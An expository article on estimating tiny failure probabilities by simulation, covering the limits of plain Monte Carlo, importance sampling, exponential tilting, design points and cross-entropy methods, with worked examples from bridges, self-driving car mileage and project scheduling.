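# Importance sampling and multilevel splitting for estimating tiny failure probabilities

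## Why can ordinary simulation not measure a tiny failure probability?

Rare-event simulation is a group of statistical methods that engineers use to estimate the probability of very unlikely outcomes, such as a building collapsing in an earthquake, an aircraft failing in turbulence or a communication network losing data. The usual way to estimate a probability by computer is to simulate a situation many times with random inputs and count how often the outcome occurs. When the outcome is rare enough, the count is nearly always zero. Two families of methods avoid this problem. Importance sampling draws the inputs from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the change. Multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation, copies the runs that come nearest to failure and continues the simulation from those copies. Both grew out of calculations about radiation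 shields in the late 1940s.

### The problem

*Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015), a survey of these methods for structures and other systems that move, gives the example of a bridge in an earthquake. The engineer does not know how the ground will shake, so the shaking is the random input, x. It is a list of the ground's acceleration at each instant of the record, so thirty seconds at fifty readings a second gives 1,500 numbers. The engineer also has to assume a probability distribution for x, called the input distribution, with density f(x). A common method filters random noise so that it has the frequencies of real ground motion, then makes it swell and die away as an earthquake does.

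The simulator is a program that takes one such list and computes how the bridge moves. From each run the engineer calculates a score, here the furthest that the deck swings sideways at any moment. If the score passes a threshold b, the bridge has failed. The failure event E is the set of all inputs x for which that happens, and the probability wanted is the share of the input distribution that lies inside it:

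p = ∫_E f(x) dx

The same form covers more complicated kinds of failure. If the bridge fails when any one of several parts is overloaded, the engineer can divide each part's load by its limit and use the largest ratio as the score, with 1 as the threshold. If it fails only when all the parts are overloaded, the score is the smallest ratio. Uncertain properties of the bridge, such as its stiffness, can be included in x along with the shaking. Here p is the probability of failure per earthquake, so calculating a yearly probability also requires the frequency of earthquakes.

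Here p is the simulator's failure probability. Making more runs reduces the sampling error, which is the difference between p and its estimate, but does not change the model-form error, which is the difference between p and the real bridge's failure probability.

The integral usually can't be solved exactly, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Beck and Zuev point out that no exact solution exists even for the probability that a single weight on a spring, under Gaussian random shaking, passes a threshold during some interval. Adding up f(x) over a grid of points fails too, because a grid with only two values for each of 1,500 inputs has 2 to the power 1,500 points.

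### Counting failures

Plain Monte Carlo draws N inputs independently from f, runs the simulator on each, counts the k runs that fail, and estimates p as k/N.

How far off will the estimate be? Each run contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p, and since 1 squared is 1 and 0 squared is 0, the mean of its square is p as well. The variance of one run is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of N independent runs add up to Np(1 − p), and dividing the count by N divides its variance by N², which leaves

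variance of k/N = p(1 − p)/N

On average the estimate is exactly right, and its standard deviation is the square root of this variance. For a rare event that number always looks small, which is misleading, since p is small too. The useful measure is the relative error, the standard deviation divided by p (engineers call it the coefficient of variation):

relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

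The product Np is the number of failures the engineer can expect to see. So the precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures, and the successful runs add almost nothing. A relative error of 10% takes about a hundred failures, whatever p is. If p is one in a million, a hundred failures take a hundred million runs:

N ≈ 1/(p × 0.1²) = 1/(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻²) = 10⁸

At one minute per run, those runs would take 190 years of computing. A structure one-tenth as likely to fail needs ten times as many runs for the same relative error, and each further halving of the error takes four times as many.

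If an engineer makes far fewer runs, say 10,000, with p still at one in a million, then about 99 times in 100 no run fails and the estimate is zero. In nearly all the remaining cases one run fails, and the estimate is one in ten thousand, a hundred times too high. The average over many such studies is correct, but no single study gives an estimate close to p. The engineer can't easily tell how far off the estimate is, because the relative error is usually estimated by putting k/N in place of the unknown p in the formula, which means dividing by zero when k = 0.

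Plain Monte Carlo has one great advantage, which the faster methods partly give up. The formula for its relative error does not depend on the number of inputs or on the shape of the failure event. It is the same for three inputs or three thousand, and for failures that form a single cluster or are scattered across many small regions. Beck and Zuev note that even a fractal shape would do no harm. The method can be used without knowing where the failures are, but as a result nearly all its runs fall where there are none.

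### When no run fails

Ten thousand runs without a failure are still evidence, and there is a simple way to say how much. If the failure probability is p, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, p ≈ 3/N. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that p is below 3 in 10,000. To claim that p is below one in a million, the engineer needs three million runs without a failure.

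The result is an upper bound on p, not an estimate of it. In the example above, where the true p is one in a million, the bound from 10,000 runs is 300 times the true value. A bridge that could never fail would give the same bound, because it would also show no failures in 10,000 runs.

A Bayesian calculation gives almost the same upper bound. Beck and Zuev start from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the first run. After N runs without a failure, the 95th percentile of the resulting distribution is again about 3/N. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because a uniform prior gives only a one-in-a-million probability that p is below one in a million. Someone with good reasons to think the bridge is sound would start from a different prior, and the conclusion would then depend more on those reasons than on the runs.

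The same arithmetic applies to real-world trials, and its best-known use concerns self-driving cars. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. They used the 2013 American road-death rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as a benchmark and treated each mile as a trial that either ends in a death or does not. A fleet with no deaths would have to drive 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or about 275 million miles, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

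Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles on their own between 2009 and 2015 without a death. By the 3/N rule, this showed only that their death rate was below roughly 230 per 100 million miles, a limit about 200 times the human rate. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. The rule supports this, since 10 million miles without a death would only lower the limit to 30 deaths per 100 million miles, still more than 27 times the human rate.

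The 275 million miles are enough only if the fleet causes no deaths over that distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three on average and would have only a 5% chance of causing none, so it would almost always fail the test. A fleet ten times safer would still fail about one time in four. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distances needed for two more realistic aims: estimating the rate to within 20%, and having an 80% chance of showing that a fleet is better than human drivers when it is in truth 20% better.

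| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a fleet 20% better than human drivers is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

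The 8.8 billion miles in the second row follow from the same law as the number of bridge runs. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, so a margin of 20% requires a relative error of about 10%, and therefore about a hundred failures. Kalra and Paddock calculate 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the fleet of a hundred cars. Crashes are common enough to count in a few years of driving, but deaths are too rare, and safer cars would have to be driven even further to demonstrate their lower death rate. The human rate used for comparison also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

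A mile of empty motorway tests a car less than a mile of city traffic in the rain, so miles are not interchangeable trials. The benchmark also includes motorcyclists, who die at about twenty times the overall rate. Correcting for such differences might change the answer by a factor of two or three, but the gap in 2016 was a factor of several hundred.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone and would need other methods, including simulation. Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, a developer can run thousands of them in parallel, and nobody gets hurt, but the number of miles needed stays the same. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, built a highway simulator to test autonomous vehicles and started from the same formula, in which a relative error of ε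 takes about 1/(pε²) runs. They added that the resulting probability is meaningful only to the extent that one can estimate the distribution of real traffic. A clever search might quickly find one crash, a task known as falsification, but finding a crash does not show how probable crashes are. To estimate that probability, the analyst needs runs that produce many failures and has to know how much each failure should count.

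### Two ways out

Physicists and mathematicians who studied radiation shields met this problem early. A good shield stops nearly every neutron, so someone who simulates neutrons one at a time, bouncing each at random from atom to atom, will learn very little about the few that get through, which are the only dangerous ones. Herman Kahn of RAND was working on this when plain Monte Carlo was still new. In *Particle histories for plane slabs*, Kahn (1948) looked for a compromise between many easily calculated particle histories and fewer, more complicated ones.

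The first of the two ideas was written up the next year. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, found its now-standard formula in a paper that Kahn dated 14 June 1949. The physicist Gerald Goertzel followed a week later with a paper on the applications. The method was first called quota sampling. Statisticians already used that term for something else, so by 1950 Kahn and Goertzel had switched to "importance sampling", which Kahn said was Goertzel's suggestion. The idea may be older. Andral reproduces a 1950 footnote reporting a remark by the statistician W. Edwards Deming that survey samplers in the social sciences had long known the method in various forms as sampling with probability in proportion to size.

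The second idea, splitting, appears in a paper by Kahn and Theodore Harris on particle transmission. The paper comes from a 1949 symposium in Los Angeles whose proceedings came out in 1951, so sources date it differently. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) quotes the method. Whenever a particle crosses into a more important region of the shield, the simulation replaces it with two, each with half the original's weight, and follows them separately. Splitting drew fresh interest in the 1990s, when engineers needed to estimate how often a telecommunications buffer would overflow. A version called RESTART appeared in 1991.

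Importance sampling changes the distribution from which the engineer draws earthquakes to test the bridge. The new distribution produces shaking that is more violent than f would normally supply, or more nearly in time with the bridge's own sway, so many runs end in failure. The engineer then weights each failure by the probability density of its earthquake under f divided by its density under the new distribution. In splitting, the engineer draws ordinary earthquakes from f. When the deck in some run swings unusually far, the engineer restarts several copies from that moment, each with fresh shaking for the rest of the record. Importance sampling works well only if the engineer knows roughly which earthquakes bring the bridge down. For splitting, the engineer needs only a score that shows partway through a run whether failure is getting closer.

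## How does importance sampling work?

In importance sampling, the altered distribution from which the engineer draws earthquakes is the proposal distribution. Let g be its density. Multiplying and dividing by g inside the integral for p gives

p = ∫_E f(x) dx = ∫_E [f(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx

The integral has the same value as before, but it is now an average over inputs drawn from g. The ratio w(x) = f(x)/g(x) is the importance weight. If g produces a certain kind of earthquake a thousand times as often as f does, each one that collapses the bridge counts as a thousandth of a failure.

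In practice the engineer draws N inputs from g, runs the simulator on each, adds up the weights of the failing runs and divides by N:

estimate of p = (1/N) × (sum of w(xᵢ) over the runs that fail)

The divisor is the total number of runs, including those without a failure. If g is the same as f, every weight is 1 and the method is plain Monte Carlo.

### Mean and variance

A surviving run contributes zero and a failing run contributes its weight, so the mean contribution of one run is

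∫_E w(x) g(x) dx = ∫_E f(x) dx = p

The estimate is therefore unbiased provided that g is positive at every point of E where f is positive. If g cannot produce some of the failures, the estimate is too low on average by exactly the probability of those failures under f. This support condition applies only to failures, so the proposal can leave out harmless earthquakes.

The mean square of a run's contribution is the integral of w²g over E. Since wg = f, that equals the integral of wf, and

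variance of the estimate = (1/N) × (∫_E w(x) f(x) dx − p²)

For plain Monte Carlo the integral is p, which gives a variance of p(1 − p)/N. For any other proposal it is p times the average weight of the failures that f would naturally produce. Importance sampling beats plain Monte Carlo when that average is below 1 and does worse when it is above 1, and the average can even be infinite. In the lectures *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) therefore warns against proposals with thin tails, because g is in the denominator of the weight and a failure that g rarely produces can have an enormous weight.

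### The perfect proposal

The variance would be zero if every run contributed the same amount. Since the contributions average p, that amount would have to be p itself, so every run would have to fail with weight p. Only one density does this:

g*(x) = f(x)/p inside E, and 0 outside

The density g* is the input distribution conditioned on failure. It produces only earthquakes that destroy the bridge, in their natural proportions, and a single run from it gives p exactly. But its formula contains p, so calculating the weights requires already knowing p. Beck and Zuev add that drawing from g* is also hard. The obvious way is to draw from f and discard the samples in which the bridge survives, which is as slow as plain Monte Carlo.

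If a density is known only up to a constant, a version of the estimator can cancel the constant by dividing by the sum of the weights of all the runs, failing or not. The proposal must then cover harmless inputs too, which rules out g*. Owen shows that the best proposal for this version puts half its runs in the failure event. Owen's formula implies that the estimator's relative error cannot fall much below 2/√N, so a relative error of 10% takes about 400 runs.

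The analyst still needs a density that resembles g* and that they can write down. They can build one from knowledge of how the system fails, or use an algorithm to fit one to earlier runs.

### A worked example

Let Z be a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let failure mean Z > 5. Normal tables give p = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, so the method can be checked against the right answer. As the proposal, take a normal distribution with the same spread, centred at 5. Dividing one density by the other gives the weight:

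w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−5)²/2) = e^(12.5 − 5x)

Half the runs now fail. A run at 5.1 contributes 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ and a run at 6 contributes one-ninetieth as much. A run at 4.9 contributes nothing because it does not fail.

The variance requires the integral of w(x)f(x) from 5 upwards. The exponent of the product is 12.5 − 5x − x²/2, which equals 25 − (x + 5)²/2. The integral is therefore e²⁵ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 10:

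e²⁵ × 7.62 × 10⁻²⁴ = 5.49 × 10⁻¹³

Dividing the second moment by p² gives 6.68, and subtracting 1 leaves a relative variance of about 5.7 per run. The relative error of N runs is √(5.7/N), so reaching 10% takes about 570 runs, compared with 350 million for plain Monte Carlo.

For a proposal centred at any other point m, the same calculation gives a relative variance of e^(m²) × P(Z > 5 + m)/p² − 1.

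| Centre of the proposal | Share of runs that fail | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Monte Carlo) | 1 in 3.5 million | 350 million |
| 3 | 2.3% | 6,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 570 |
| 7 | 97.7% | 4,000 |
| 10 | nearly all | 120 million |

A proposal that produces mostly failures can still be a poor one. With the centre at 10, nearly every run fails, but a typical run has a weight of about 10⁻²². Almost all of p comes from values just above 5, which this proposal hardly ever produces.

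*Further Variance Reduction Methods* (Haugh, 2017) applies the same shift to a claim from the financial crisis. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs explained a fund's losses by saying there had been 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. Haugh estimates the probability of one such move at between 3.053 and 3.074 × 10⁻¹³⁸, using ten million runs with the proposal centred at 25. The sampling error is tiny, and the sensible conclusion is that returns do not follow a normal distribution.

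### Exponential tilting

Moving a normal distribution to the threshold is one case of a more general recipe, exponential tilting. It multiplies the input density by e^(tx) and rescales the result so that it integrates to 1:

f_t(x) = e^(tx) f(x)/M(t), where M(t) is the average of e^(tX) under f

A positive t makes large values more common. Tilting a standard normal distribution by t moves its mean to t without changing its spread. Tilting a fair coin gives a biased coin. Tilting requires M(t) to be finite, which excludes inputs with heavy tails.

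Why this change and not some other? Suppose failure means that the sum S of n independent inputs reaches na, so that their average reaches a. Tilting every input by t gives a run the weight M(t)ⁿe^(−tS), which depends on the inputs only through their sum. Every failing run has S of at least na, so for positive t no failing run can weigh more than

[M(t) e^(−ta)]ⁿ

Haugh picks the t that minimizes this upper bound. This is the t that gives each tilted input a mean of a, so the expected value of the sum equals the threshold.

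Large-deviations theory, the study of how fast such probabilities shrink as n grows, explains why this works so well. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) starts from the standard result that the probability of the average of normal inputs exceeding a shrinks roughly like e^(−na²/2). For other inputs, a²/2 is replaced by a rate I(a), the maximum of ta − ln M(t) over t. The t that gives this maximum also gives the lowest ceiling, which is therefore e^(−nI(a)). The largest possible weight of a failing run thus shrinks at the same exponential rate as p, and the mean square shrinks at the same rate as p², the smallest value it could have. The ceiling can still be well above p. In the example at threshold 5, it is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, or thirteen times p.

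When the inputs have several components, the analyst finds the lowest-rate point of the failure event, then tilts the inputs so that their mean is that point. *Efficient simulation of density and probability of large deviations* (Dey, Juneja and Agarwal, 2018) credits this method to Sadowsky and Bucklew. The efficiency proof assumes that the failure event is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

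A random walk shows how much the strength of the tilt matters. In *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, Biondini (2015) considers a walk of 100 steps, each equally likely to go left or right, and estimates the probability that it ends at least 70 steps to the right. This requires at least 85 right steps and has probability 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. None of 100,000 fair walks ended more than 50 steps to the right. Biondini then raises the probability of a right step to q = 0.7. Each right step multiplies the walk's weight by 1/(2q), and each left step multiplies it by 1/(2(1 − q)).

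At q = 0.7, only about four walks in 10,000 get far enough, and the variance formula shows that a 10% relative error requires about 300,000 walks. The tilting rule sets the mean at the threshold, which gives q = 0.85 and reduces the number required to about 540. Choi and Glynn prove that with too few runs, a proposal that is tilted too weakly almost certainly produces no failures, so the estimate is zero.

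### The most probable failure point

Structural engineers use a geometric version of the same idea. They express the inputs as independent standard normal variables, which is easy for an earthquake record that the simulator already builds from random noise. The density then depends only on the distance from the origin, so the most probable failing input is the failing point nearest the origin. Engineers call this the design point, and physicists call it the instanton.

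For the bridge, the design point is one particular ground-motion record, the least improbable one that brings the deck to its threshold. Finding it is an optimisation problem: minimise |x|² among inputs whose score reaches b. The usual methods need the gradient of the score, which gives the effect of a small change in each input. The engineer then centres the normal distribution at the design point x*, and the weight becomes

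w(x) = exp(|x*|²/2 − x*·x)

This depends only on how far x extends in the direction of x*. If the boundary of the failure event is flat and lies five units from the origin, the problem reduces to the worked example, and 570 runs are enough whether there is one input or 1,500.

Real failure boundaries are rarely this simple. In one of Haugh's examples, there are two normal inputs and failure means x₁² + x₂² ≥ 50. The boundary is a circle around the origin, so all its points are equally near the origin and there is no single point on which to centre the proposal. Haugh keeps the centre at the origin and widens the proposal to a standard deviation of 5, so that the average of x₁² + x₂² is 50. About 37% of runs then fail, and by the variance formula about 3,400 runs give a 10% relative error for a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹.

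When there are several separate points to aim at, Owen suggests sampling from a mixture. Each run picks one of the points at random and draws the input from a distribution centred there. The weight then uses the density of the whole mixture. The mixture covers only the ways of failing that are already known.

### Systems that change over time

A bridge can fail at any instant of the record, and each instant has its own design point. For a structure that responds linearly to Gaussian shaking, the deck's position at one instant is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the set of records that push it past the threshold at that instant has a flat boundary. Au and Beck published an algorithm in 2001 that uses this property. It picks an instant at random, favouring those at which a crossing is more likely, and then draws a record that crosses the threshold at that instant. Beck and Zuev report a relative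 error close to 1/√N for N runs, however small p is, so 100 runs give an error of about 10%. They are much less optimistic about structures in general, because a good proposal is hard to construct when there are many inputs.

The difficulty comes from the weights. When a simulation draws fresh random numbers at every step, the probability density of a whole path is the product of the densities of its steps. The weight is therefore also a product, with another random factor for each altered step. Owen illustrates the problem with a software project of ten tasks, each with a random duration. The project takes about 18 days on average, and the goal is to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70 days. Owen first made the average duration of every task four times as long. In 10,000 runs, one run had 43% of the total weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path,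 where any delay holds up the whole project. Lengthening the other six had mostly added noise to the weights. With 200,000 runs, this second change gave a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of about 1%, and a variance about 1,200 times smaller than plain Monte Carlo's.

A path's weight depends only on the steps up to the moment of failure. Haugh's example is an insurance company that, on average, collects more in premiums than it pays in claims. It is ruined if its accumulated losses ever reach its reserve a. A plain simulation has no definite stopping point, because a surviving company could still fail later. Tilting the claims and the times between them can make the company lose money on average, and then every path ends in ruin. If the analyst chooses the positive t for which M(t) = 1, the number of claims drops out of the weight, which becomes e^(−tS), where S is the accumulated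 loss at ruin. Since S is at least a, no weight can exceed e^(−ta).

The proposal can also change during a run, based on the outcomes so far. Dey and colleagues describe a method by Blanchet, Leder and Glynn that recalculates it at every step. For example, if 38 of the first 40 coin tosses came up heads, reaching 85 heads in 100 tosses requires only 47 from the remaining 60, so the method lowers the probability of heads to 47/60, or about 0.78. For sums of this kind, with a smooth and convex failure event, the relative error per run stays bounded however rare the event becomes.

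In continuous time the proposal adds a push u(t) to the random forcing B. A result called Girsanov's theorem gives the weight:

w = exp(−∫ u dB − ½ ∫ u² dt)

The longer the push lasts, the more widely the weights scatter. This is a serious problem in molecular simulation, where a very long time may pass before a protein changes shape. In *Importance sampling with unbounded random stopping times*, Hartmann, Jöster and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of push as a control problem, in which each push has a cost, and calculate the probability directly from the lowest achievable cost, without using weights. Because they can solve the control problem only approximately, the estimate is generally biased. They also discuss cases in which a zero-variance proposal is useless because its simulated paths never end.

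### Improving on the classical shift

Even in the worked example, the shifted normal distribution is a poor approximation of the perfect proposal. Under the original distribution, failures exceed the threshold of 5 by only 0.19 on average, while failures drawn from the proposal exceed it by 0.80. Most of the proposal's failures therefore have negligible weight.

Owen lists a proposal with a different shape, which adds an exponential variable y, here with mean 1/5, to the threshold. The weight is then 2.97 × 10⁻⁷ × e^(−y²/2), which hardly varies because y is usually small. The relative variance drops from 5.7 to 0.005, so a single run has a relative error of about 7%.

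Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, extend this idea to many inputs and curved boundaries. They prove that the relative error of the classical shift to the design point grows slowly but without stopping as the event becomes rarer, and offer two remedies. One keeps the classical proposal and fits a parabola to the boundary at the design point. A known approximation to the probability beyond the parabola is the exact mean of a suitably weighted control quantity. The same runs also estimate this mean, so the analyst can see the error in that estimate and use it to remove much of the error in the main one. The other remedy uses a new proposal, which is exponential outward from the parabola and has a sideways spread adjusted to the curvature. It also sends a small share of runs to the near side of the parabola, because the true boundary may dip below it. An earlier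 suggestion by other researchers left out those runs, and leaving them out would violate the support condition and bias the estimate.

Li and colleagues tested both on a model of water waves with 2,000 random inputs, using 10,000 runs each time. For a wave height with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴, the relative error was 14% with the classical shift, 3.9% with the correction and 0.8% with the new proposal. At a probability of about 10⁻⁷, which is closer to practical use, the errors were 6.6%, 4.9% and 3.8%, so the new proposal would need about two-thirds fewer runs than the classical shift for the same accuracy. At probabilities of a few in ten thousand, the new proposal did worse than the classical shift because failures spread well beyond the region where the parabola fits. A blend of the old and new proposals did better than either at the larger probabilities.

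All these versions need a smooth boundary, a simulator that supplies gradients and a single design point that dominates the rest. Li and colleagues note that the last condition is hard to verify when there are many inputs, and that if it fails, the shift can produce a larger variance than plain Monte Carlo.

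## Can a good proposal distribution be learned automatically?

Centring a proposal on the design point requires gradients and a good idea of how the system fails. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in 1999, requires much less. It runs the simulator, fits a better proposal to the runs that came nearest to failure, and repeats until failures are common.

### The cross-entropy method

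The analyst first chooses a family of densities g_v, such as normal distributions with an adjustable centre v. The aim is to find the member of the family closest to the ideal proposal g*, the input distribution conditioned on failure. The method measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(g*, g_v) = ∫ g*(x) ln[g*(x)/g_v(x)] dx

This is the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, averaged over the failures that would occur naturally. It is zero when the densities are the same and infinite if g_v assigns zero density to some failures.

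Only the g_v part of the logarithm depends on v. Since g* equals f/p inside E, minimising the divergence is the same as maximising

∫_E f(x) ln g_v(x) dx

The unknown p has dropped out, because it only rescales the integral. Runs from any earlier proposal can supply an estimate of this integral, provided that each failing run carries its importance weight. The analyst therefore picks the v that maximises the sum of w(xᵢ) ln g_v(xᵢ) over the failing runs, which is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting with weights. If v is the centre of a normal distribution, the answer is a weighted average:

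new v = (sum of w(xᵢ)xᵢ) / (sum of w(xᵢ)), over the runs that fail

The same formula works for several other standard families. In *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013) argue for minimising the divergence rather than the variance mainly because it has this simple solution, which minimising the variance usually lacks.

For a rare event the formula is useless at first, because no run fails and both sums are empty. The method therefore works through a series of easier thresholds:

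1. Take the input distribution as the first proposal, and choose a fraction ρ, usually between 1% and 10%.
2. Draw N inputs from the current proposal, run the simulator and rank the runs by score.
3. Set a temporary threshold at the score that the top fraction ρ of the runs reach. If this is above the real threshold b, use b.
4. Apply the update formula to the runs that reach the temporary threshold, using their importance weights under the current proposal.
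5. If the temporary threshold is still below b, go back to step 2 with the new proposal.
6. Otherwise, draw a fresh sample from the new proposal and calculate the usual importance sampling estimate.

Kroese and colleagues suggest about 1,000 runs for each round of fitting and 100,000 for the final estimate.

The worked example from the previous section, in which a standard normal variable has to exceed 5, shows the steps. Let the family be normal distributions with standard deviation 1, and let ρ be 5%. With enough runs per round for chance to play no part, three rounds are enough:

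| Round | Centre of the proposal | Temporary threshold | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.64 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 3.71 | 3.95 |
| 3 | 3.95 | 5 | 5.19 |

In the first round every weight is 1, so the new centre is the average of the top 5% of runs. In the second, the runs above 3.71 average 4.13, but this proposal produces too many large values, and weighting lowers the average to 3.95. In the third, the top 5% begin at 5.59, which is above the real failure threshold, so that threshold replaces the 5% cutoff. About 15% of the runs exceed it. The final centre, 5.19, is the average value of failures under the original distribution. A proposal centred there needs about 570 runs for a 10% relative error, the same as the analyst's hand-chosen shift to 5.

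The method is more useful when the right choice is less obvious. Owen had to work out which tasks of a ten-task project to lengthen. Kroese and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a similar network of ten activities, each with an average duration of 1, to estimate the probability that the project takes at least 20. After five rounds of 100,000 runs, the fitted average durations ranged from 1.2 to 4.0. The lowest was for an activity whose only path through the network has just two activities, so it rarely delays the project. A final million runs gave a probability of 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of about 2%, whereas a million plain Monte Carlo runs produced three failures. On a smaller network, *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) matched the accuracy of 100 million plain runs in about a two-thousandth of the computing time.

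### A smooth replacement for the threshold

With ρ at 5%, 95 runs out of every 100 have no influence on the next proposal beyond setting the threshold. In 2019 Papaioannou, Geyer and Straub published an improved cross-entropy method that uses all of them. When it fits the proposal, it replaces the yes-or-no test for failure with a smooth function of the score s:

Φ((s − b)/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With b = 5 and σ = 2, a run that scores 3 counts as 0.16 of a failure, a run that scores 5 as 0.5 and a run that scores 7 as 0.84. As σ shrinks, the function approaches a step at b, so lowering σ replaces raising the temporary threshold. In each round, σ is set to keep the standard deviation of the fitting weights near a fixed multiple of their mean. The rounds end when the smooth function is close enough to the real test, and the final estimate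 uses the real test.

The 2019 method also uses a different family of proposals. With many normal inputs, nearly all samples lie at about the same distance from the origin. For the bridge's 1,500 inputs, this distance is about 39 and rarely varies by more than 2. The proposal is therefore a mixture whose components model the direction and the distance separately.

Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, point out two weaknesses. The user has to guess the number of components, and the components have such light tails that estimating a very small probability takes many rounds. Their variant, Safe-ICE, starts with 20 components and adds a penalty that removes the unnecessary ones. It also pairs each component with a heavy-tailed one, which produces more inputs far from the origin. The heavy-tailed components generate all the runs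 in the first round, and their share then falls towards zero as σ shrinks.

Gao and Karniadakis compared the two methods on several problems, with 1,000 runs per round and 50 repetitions. The table gives results for the smallest probability in each test. The first figure is the error of the average estimate, and the second is the spread of the estimates as a percentage of their average.

| Test | Safe-ICE | Improved method, fewer components | Improved method, more components |
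|---|---|---|---|
| Four failure regions, 2 inputs | 1.5%, 9% | 3.7%, 12% | 58%, 100% |
| Three failure regions, 2 inputs | 8.4%, 15% | 24%, 7% | 31%, 32% |
| Shaken structure that yields, 10 inputs | under 0.1%, 16% | 2.8%, 18% | 9.9%, 40% |
| Heat conduction, 10 inputs | 0.6%, 4% | 1.3%, 4% | 9.2%, 30% |

Safe-ICE also needed fewer rounds, averaging 3.3 in the first test against 7.5 and 11.7. Extra components made the older method worse, even when the number of components matched the number of failure regions. More worryingly, in the second row, the older method's estimates with three components agreed with one another to within about 7%, but their average was 24% off because the proposals kept missing the third region.

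None of these tests had more than 20 inputs, so they do not show how well Safe-ICE would do on a problem like the bridge. Gao and Karniadakis acknowledge that the heavy tails offer little benefit in high dimensions, where nearly all the probability lies at about the same distance from the origin. The heavy-tailed partners help find the failures, but the last round uses almost none of them, so they give little protection against extreme weights in the final estimate.

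### Richer families and what they cost

A more flexible family can get closer to g*, but a smaller divergence does not guarantee an estimate with smaller variance, as Li and colleagues show for the tail of a normal distribution. If the analyst in the worked example fits the standard deviation as well as the centre, the proposal with the smallest divergence is centred at 5.19 with a standard deviation of only 0.18, because natural failures bunch just above 5. Further out, the proposal's density falls much faster than f, so the weights grow without limit and the estimate's variance is infinite. This happens whenever the proposal's variance is less than half that of f.

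The practical harm is small in this example because values above 6 make up just 0.3% of p, even though the proposal produces one only about three times in a million runs. Li and colleagues tested a cross-entropy sampler on a harder problem, a system with two variables under random forcing. The reported errors were small in most repetitions but occasionally very large.

A system that can fail in several separate ways calls for a mixture, which has no one-step update formula. The usual algorithm estimates how likely each run is to belong to each component, then finds the parameters that best fit each component's share of the runs, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. The number of parameters rises quickly, and a mixture of four normal distributions over 100 inputs has more than 20,000 if each has its own covariance matrix (the table of the inputs' variances and covariances).

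In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) warn that a single proposal can concentrate on one way of failing and miss the others. They run many proposals at once and update each by cross-entropy. They compute the weights from the proposals' combined density, as in Owen's mixtures, so an input that is improbable under one proposal does not get an extreme weight if another covers it.

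A kernel density estimate puts a small bump of probability around each failing input from a pilot run. It can take almost any shape, but it is unreliable in the tails and needs far more pilot samples as the number of inputs grows. A normalising flow is a neural network that turns standard normal numbers into proposal samples through a chain of reversible steps. The importance weights require the density of every sample, which the analyst can calculate from how much each step stretches or compresses the space. A flow can bend one cloud of points into a complicated shape. But training it takes many small adjustments, and a network with thousands of parameters can easily fit the noise in a small sample. When each simulator run takes a minute, collecting the failing runs needed for training may take longer than computing the final estimate.

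Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, bounded the error of importance sampling when the analyst builds a proposal from N pilot samples and then draws n new samples from it. One part of their bounds shrinks like 1/√n, and another depends on the gap between the learned density and its target. They also analysed a safeguard called a defensive mixture, which takes a small share δ of the samples from a fixed distribution φ and the rest from the learned one.

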